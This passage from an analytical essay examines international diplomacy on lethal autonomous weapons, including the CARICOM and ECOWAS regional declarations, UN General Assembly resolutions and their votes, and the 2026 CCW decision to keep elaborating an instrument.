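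The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) held its own conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, that September. Its security agency hosted the event, and Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) lists the campaign as a partner, so the account comes from a co-organiser. Government representatives from CARICOM states attended, along with the ICRC and UN agencies. Few Caribbean states belonged to the CCW, so this meeting did the most to involve states outside it.

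It also produced the most demanding text, in which the CARICOM states declared that they would work for a treaty prohibiting weapons that nobody can predict or control, as well as weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The G15's founders had proposed this second ban and then left it out of their draft protocol. The declaration also deals with criminals, border security and policing, and lists discrimination on grounds including race, ethnicity and gender.

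The Philippines hosted an Indo-Pacific regional meeting in Manila in December 2023, which Future of Life Institute (2024) includes in its timeline of the road to a treaty. The meeting appears to have produced discussion but no commitments. Four months later, West African governments cited the Belén and CARICOM texts by name, but no text from Manila. The meeting therefore gave states outside the CCW at most a chance to take part in the discussion.

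Those West African governments met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, on 17–18 April 2024 as members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), they promised to support the urgent negotiation of a treaty and to work towards a common regional position. They were especially worried that armed groups and criminal networks would get hold of the weapons in a region where poor control of the arms trade had already made conflicts worse. The communiqué gives the position of ECOWAS states without naming those present, so it is unclear how many of them were outside the CCW.

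The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023. Sierra Leone helped draft it, and the governments that later met in Freetown cited it among the reasons for their own text. Before the vote, CARICOM states had encouraged work in the General Assembly, and Stop Killer Robots had urged those states to sponsor and support a resolution that autumn.

### Do the blocs deserve more credit?

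CARICOM and ECOWAS are regional blocs, and their declarations seem to do more than repeat earlier statements of solidarity. The CARICOM text in particular contains a position that the expert group had dropped. Both organisations are much smaller than the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 125 members, and their members share more security problems. Bhila's complaint therefore seems to be about large blocs with divided interests, and it doesn't show that regional cooperation in general is ineffective.

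Bhila's case for expert groups partly holds, because Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone each hosted a conference and were all among the G15's earliest members. They had the knowledge and the contacts, and the regional meetings brought in more states than the G15's fifteen. A larger group has little extra formal power under the consensus rule, but votes in New York are decided by numbers. None of the regional declarations is a draft treaty, though, and the diplomats still needed a small group with expertise to write one.

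Ingvild Bode, who later wrote with Bhila on bias, had given the large blocs more credit. *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode, 2019) challenges the division of the world into Western countries that make international norms (shared standards of appropriate behaviour) and others that only receive them. Bode counted formal contributions at the CCW talks on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2019, observed two sessions and interviewed two experts. Between 2014 and 2018, the number of Global South states contributing doubled, and the number of contributing states that supported a preventive ban, most of them from the South, rose from 5 to 18.

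Her figures also show that participation remained unequal. Of the 72 CCW members from the Global South, 39 (54%) had contributed, compared with 66% of the other 53 members, all from the Global North.

Bode and Bhila disagree most over the blocs' joint statements. Bode treats the Non-Aligned Movement's call for a negotiating mandate in 2017 and the African Group's statement of April 2018 as signs that Southern states were becoming more forceful and coordinated. The African Group called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to let machines decide who lives or dies. Bhila sees statements from the same period mainly as evidence that the blocs lacked the expertise to write law.

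Bode and Bhila are partly measuring different things. Bode counts growing support for an idea as part of making a norm, so repetition helps, while Bhila wants to know who can turn the idea into legal text. But the African Group also developed its position. It supported a ban in 2018, and by 2021, as the ECOWAS communiqué recalls, it wanted a treaty combining prohibitions with regulations to ensure meaningful human control. The Non-Aligned Movement also submitted a working paper in 2021. Bode traces the G15's central concept, meaningful human control, to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, and notes that Ecuador had been objecting since 2014 to letting machines decide whom to kill.

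Bhila's criticism is more convincing when applied to the African Union. Bruun lists all 55 of its members as supporters of a treaty, and in 2021 one of its bodies, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, called attention to the need for human control. But in *Priorities for Africa*, a Stimson Center brief, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) found that the African Union did not take part in the CCW's 2024 meetings, although the European Union did. The African Union approved a continental AI strategy in July 2024, which Tombe and Kilungu discuss mainly as a guide for national policy and oversight.

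Seventeen African states reportedly took part in 2024, about twice as many as were on the provisional list from spring 2023. In April 2026, Tombe and Kilungu still thought that African policymakers largely discussed autonomous weapons behind closed doors, and they urged the African Union to start attending. By then, a politically mixed group of states from several regions had declared the chair's rolling text in Geneva a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*.

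## The General Assembly resolutions and their effect on the Geneva talks

States that wanted a treaty could not outvote its opponents in Geneva, so from 2023 they also raised the subject in the General Assembly. Bhila is wary of voting because states may vote on a text they had no part in drafting, and he thinks consensus produces more effective rules. *Strained missions* was published after the first resolution on autonomous weapons but does not analyse it, so its comparison of voting and consensus is about forums in general.

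Bhila's evidence for the contrast between political voting and technical consensus is thin. He cites one interview, from 16 October 2023, about two weeks before the Assembly's First Committee first voted on autonomous weapons. He also writes that customary law (unwritten rules that states follow because they consider themselves bound) develops through the consensus system. But votes can contribute to it too. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of customary law, depending on their content and how states adopted them.

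India supplied a better example for Bhila's position than any he gives. *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the UN General Assembly's record of the debate on 1 November 2023, includes India's reasons for abstaining on a text about the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Governments negotiated that treaty outside the CCW, and India has not joined it. India did accept the CCW's weaker protocol on mines, and it told the committee that it had therefore stopped making mines that detectors cannot find. So a consensus text bound a large army that the stronger treaty could not. But India also said it had a moratorium on exporting mines and attended the treaty's meetings as an observer, so the ban may have influenced it anyway.

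Southern states sometimes object to votes too. At the same meeting, Cuba complained that states had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty through a "premature vote" and that the treaty favoured arms exporters. Cuba evidently doesn't oppose all voting, since two years later it was among the sponsors of a resolution on autonomous weapons.

Critics object to the CCW partly because of who is missing from it. On whom the choice of forum includes or excludes, Bhila cites a 2022 chapter by Thompson Chengeta, the legal scholar who described the deletion of the paragraph on discrimination in 2019. Chengeta asks whether the convention is the right framework for a new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) adds that states could give more attention in the Assembly to human rights law, ethics, proliferation and the risk of an arms race.

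Bhila's defence of consensus doesn't resolve the complaint about exclusion. A government learns little from technical talks it doesn't attend, and most of the states outside the CCW are the small Southern ones he is concerned about.

### What the Assembly asked for

The first resolution followed a 2022 joint statement on autonomous weapons by 70 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Austria put forward a draft resolution in 2023 and also led the next two resolutions.

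| Resolution | Austria's co-sponsors | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Full Assembly (yes–no–abstain) | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 42 | 164–5–8, 1 November 2023 | 152–4–11, 22 December 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 79/62 | 27 | 161–3–13, 5 November 2024 | 166–3–15, 2 December 2024 | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 80/57 | 21 when Austria introduced it | 156–5–8, 6 November 2025 | 164–6–7, 1 December 2025 | That the CCW complete the elements of an instrument |

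In resolution 78/241, the Assembly put autonomous weapons on its agenda for 2024 and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems they raise. This suited small missions, because a government could send in its views from home without having a seat in the CCW or sparing anyone for a week in Geneva. Most of the G15 submitted views, and so did Bhila's campaign group.

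The Secretary-General's 2024 report summarised these views but could not reconcile them. António Guterres had already taken a side himself. Human Rights Watch noted that in October 2023 he and the president of the ICRC had appealed to states to negotiate a treaty by 2026.

With resolution 79/62, the Assembly moved from collecting papers to holding consultations, which took place in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* described them as the first talks mandated in New York to include all states. But the sponsors presented them as a complement to the Geneva group, which had up to 20 days of meetings across 2024 and 2025. The consultations lasted two days, which is enough time for delegations to state their concerns but not to negotiate a treaty. Bhila's distinction between political and technical forums fits this meeting fairly well.

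The third resolution, 80/57, directed the work back to Geneva. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the Assembly called on the CCW to complete its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In the final text, published by the United Nations, the Assembly also affirmed that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. The reference to human rights law matched a concern of the G10, the coalition Bhila studied, which in 2021 had asked delegations in Geneva to consider that law.

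A fourth resolution received 163 votes in favour in late October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The date suggests that this was the First Committee vote, and no result from the full Assembly was public by 5 December 2026.

Support for the resolutions was very broad from the start and hardly changed. Among states that voted or abstained, the yes share was 91% in 2023, 90% in 2024 and 93% in 2025. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* contrasts the 166 yes votes of December 2024 with the 152 of the year before, but the number of states voting or abstaining also rose, from 167 to 184.

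A yes vote also commits a government to much less than a treaty would. In 2023 the United States told the First Committee that it was "pleased to support" the draft, but in the same statement it said the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument and opposed any parallel process outside the CCW. It supported the Secretary-General's report as a possible contribution to the Geneva talks.

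### Leaders and objectors

The voting record fits cooperation between regions better than a division between the Global South and the North. Austria, a wealthy European state, led the first three resolutions. Its fellow sponsors in 2025 included Brazil, Mexico, Sri Lanka, Belgium, Switzerland and New Zealand, according to the draft published by the United Nations. The draft also listed five members of the G15 (Costa Rica, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Sierra Leone) and two Pacific island states outside it, Kiribati and Tonga. When Austria introduced the text, it also named Vanuatu, another Pacific island state outside the G15.

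Sierra Leone's president claims that his country played a pivotal part in drafting resolution 78/241, though Austria's leadership is much better documented. The claim is plausible because Sierra Leone had been writing joint papers in Geneva since 2021, but a list of sponsors doesn't show who wrote which line, and a president has an interest in emphasising his country's role.

Bhila's complaint that states vote on texts they have not contributed to is also weaker for small states that sponsor a draft. Some may only have lent their names, but sponsorship lets a government take part in the drafting if it has the staff. The complaint applies better to the many states that voted yes without sponsoring anything.

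Twelve of the fifteen governments that withheld support from the first resolution were from the Global South, if one counts China, Türkiye and the rich Gulf monarchies. Human Rights Watch lists Belarus, India, Mali and Russia as voting against it. China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Far more states supported the resolution, so these votes are evidence of division within the South but not of general doubt.

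A year later, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against resolution 79/62, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Fifteen states abstained, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. All six except Ukraine belong to NATO, and each borders Russia or Ukraine or is itself at war, which probably made them more reluctant to limit new weapons. On the same broad count, only nine of the eighteen states that opposed the resolution or abstained were now from the Global South.

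Fiji was one of the nine states that abstained. In *Strained missions*, Bhila lists it among the small states that owe their existence to international law and have longstanding principles to guide them. Fiji may have abstained for a reason unrelated to autonomous weapons, but its abstention is a reason not to predict a state's vote from its size. The four African states that had opposed the first resolution or abstained did neither in 2024, though some may have been absent.

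The objectors had different reasons. Iran told the First Committee in 2023 that the draft did not clearly define the weapons and that human rights did not belong in it. It also objected to a paragraph acknowledging regional events, particularly one that it said had deliberately excluded some states. The regional meetings had evidently mattered enough in New York for the sponsors to mention them and for Iran to object. Iran's point about definitions resembles Bhila's general worry that governments can vote for a resolution without settling what it covers.

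Russia told the committee that autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human operators and reduce errors, that existing law was sufficient, and that it opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. In 2024 it voted separately against ten paragraphs of the draft, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

India moved the furthest towards the sponsors, voting no in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting yes in 2025. Explaining its last vote, India (2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns" and repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum. The sponsors had thus changed something to win over a non-sponsor, which is another exception to Bhila's picture of states voting on finished texts. But India is a large power, and a small mission with the same objections might have received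 less attention.

The United States supported the first resolution and neither opposed the second nor abstained on it, but it reportedly voted against 80/57 in 2025. That year it also changed its vote from yes to no on a separate resolution about military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said that this resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". Bhila writes that alignment with powerful states matters more where states vote than in the CCW, but few governments followed the United States on autonomous weapons, and most small states kept voting yes.

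### Whether the main military powers need a veto

The objectors' most substantial argument was that the discussion belonged in the Geneva group. Russia said in 2023 that "all the key States" engaged in research and practical work on these weapons already took part in the group. It said the group struck a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and defence interests, and that a second forum would divide the discussion. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but made a similar case, calling the CCW "uniquely appropriate" because military, legal and technical experts take part alongside diplomats.

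Expertise is a good reason to keep technical work in Geneva. The presence of the main powers is a weaker reason, because they also sit in the General Assembly, though they could not block a decision there. It would be more honest to argue that these governments would refuse to join a treaty adopted over their objections, as the nuclear-armed states did with the nuclear ban treaty.

But the powers may reject rules in Geneva too, even though they have a veto there. Bhila writes that Russia and the United States face no political consequences for blocking a report and gain time while no regulations are in place. A recorded vote at least makes their position public. However, Russia voted no in both 2023 and 2024, so publicity alone did not change its vote.

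### The two decisions of 2026

The Geneva group finished its text on 5 September 2026, after the late-night bargaining in which negotiators dropped the requirement of predictability. The news agency AFP said the text defined lethal autonomous weapons systems and described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text was still unpublished, but campaign groups were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

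The CCW's members were to make the next decision at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November. In a video message, Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening such negotiations.

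All of these states except Panama had sponsored the 2025 draft in New York, so mostly the same states were pressing the issue in both places. Panama was the only G15 member among the seven. That Brazil and Mexico were among them is another reason to doubt the diplomat who told Bhila in 2023 that those two countries were moving towards voluntary measures.

The seven did not get the negotiations they wanted. According to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, says around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. It attributes the weakened outcome to Russian opposition.

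The conference chair, Julien Thöni, described the result more favourably, saying that states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International saw it as only two more years of delay.

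Thöni's description is defensible. Under the November 2023 mandate, delegations were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They are now supposed to work on the instrument itself, but its nature is still undecided, and it could end up as a set of voluntary guidelines. Guterres's deadline has also effectively passed, whether it was for finishing a treaty, as Human Rights Watch describes it, or for starting negotiations, as the Associated Press reported.

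### How far New York influenced Geneva

The best evidence that the Assembly influenced the CCW is from 2023. The First Committee passed the first resolution on 1 November, and sixteen days later the CCW's members agreed by consensus on the mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. Russia had voted against the resolution, which it saw as an attempt to undermine the Geneva group and move the subject elsewhere, but it did not block the mandate. It may have preferred a more ambitious programme in Geneva, where it could veto decisions, to a rival process in New York. But the old mandate covered only 2022 and 2023, so members would have had to decide what to do next even if the Assembly had not voted.

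The September text is weaker evidence. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW to complete its elements, and the group did so the following year. The resolution may have encouraged delegations to finish, but the group's three-year mandate was already due to end that year, and the chair had been revising a draft since 2024.

In November, only weeks after 163 states had voted yes in New York, the CCW's members still left open whether new rules would be binding, which shows the limits of a majority. Roughly 100 states support binding rules in Geneva. That number is lower partly because the CCW has fewer members, and probably also because states commit to little by voting for the resolutions.

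The Geneva decision may in turn restrain the Assembly. India and other states that insist on the CCW can now argue that the Assembly should wait until 2028. Supporters of a treaty could still start negotiations in the Assembly by a simple majority, unless it decided to require two thirds. The roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules in Geneva would already be a majority of the UN's members if they voted together, and Caribbean states outside the CCW would add to their number.
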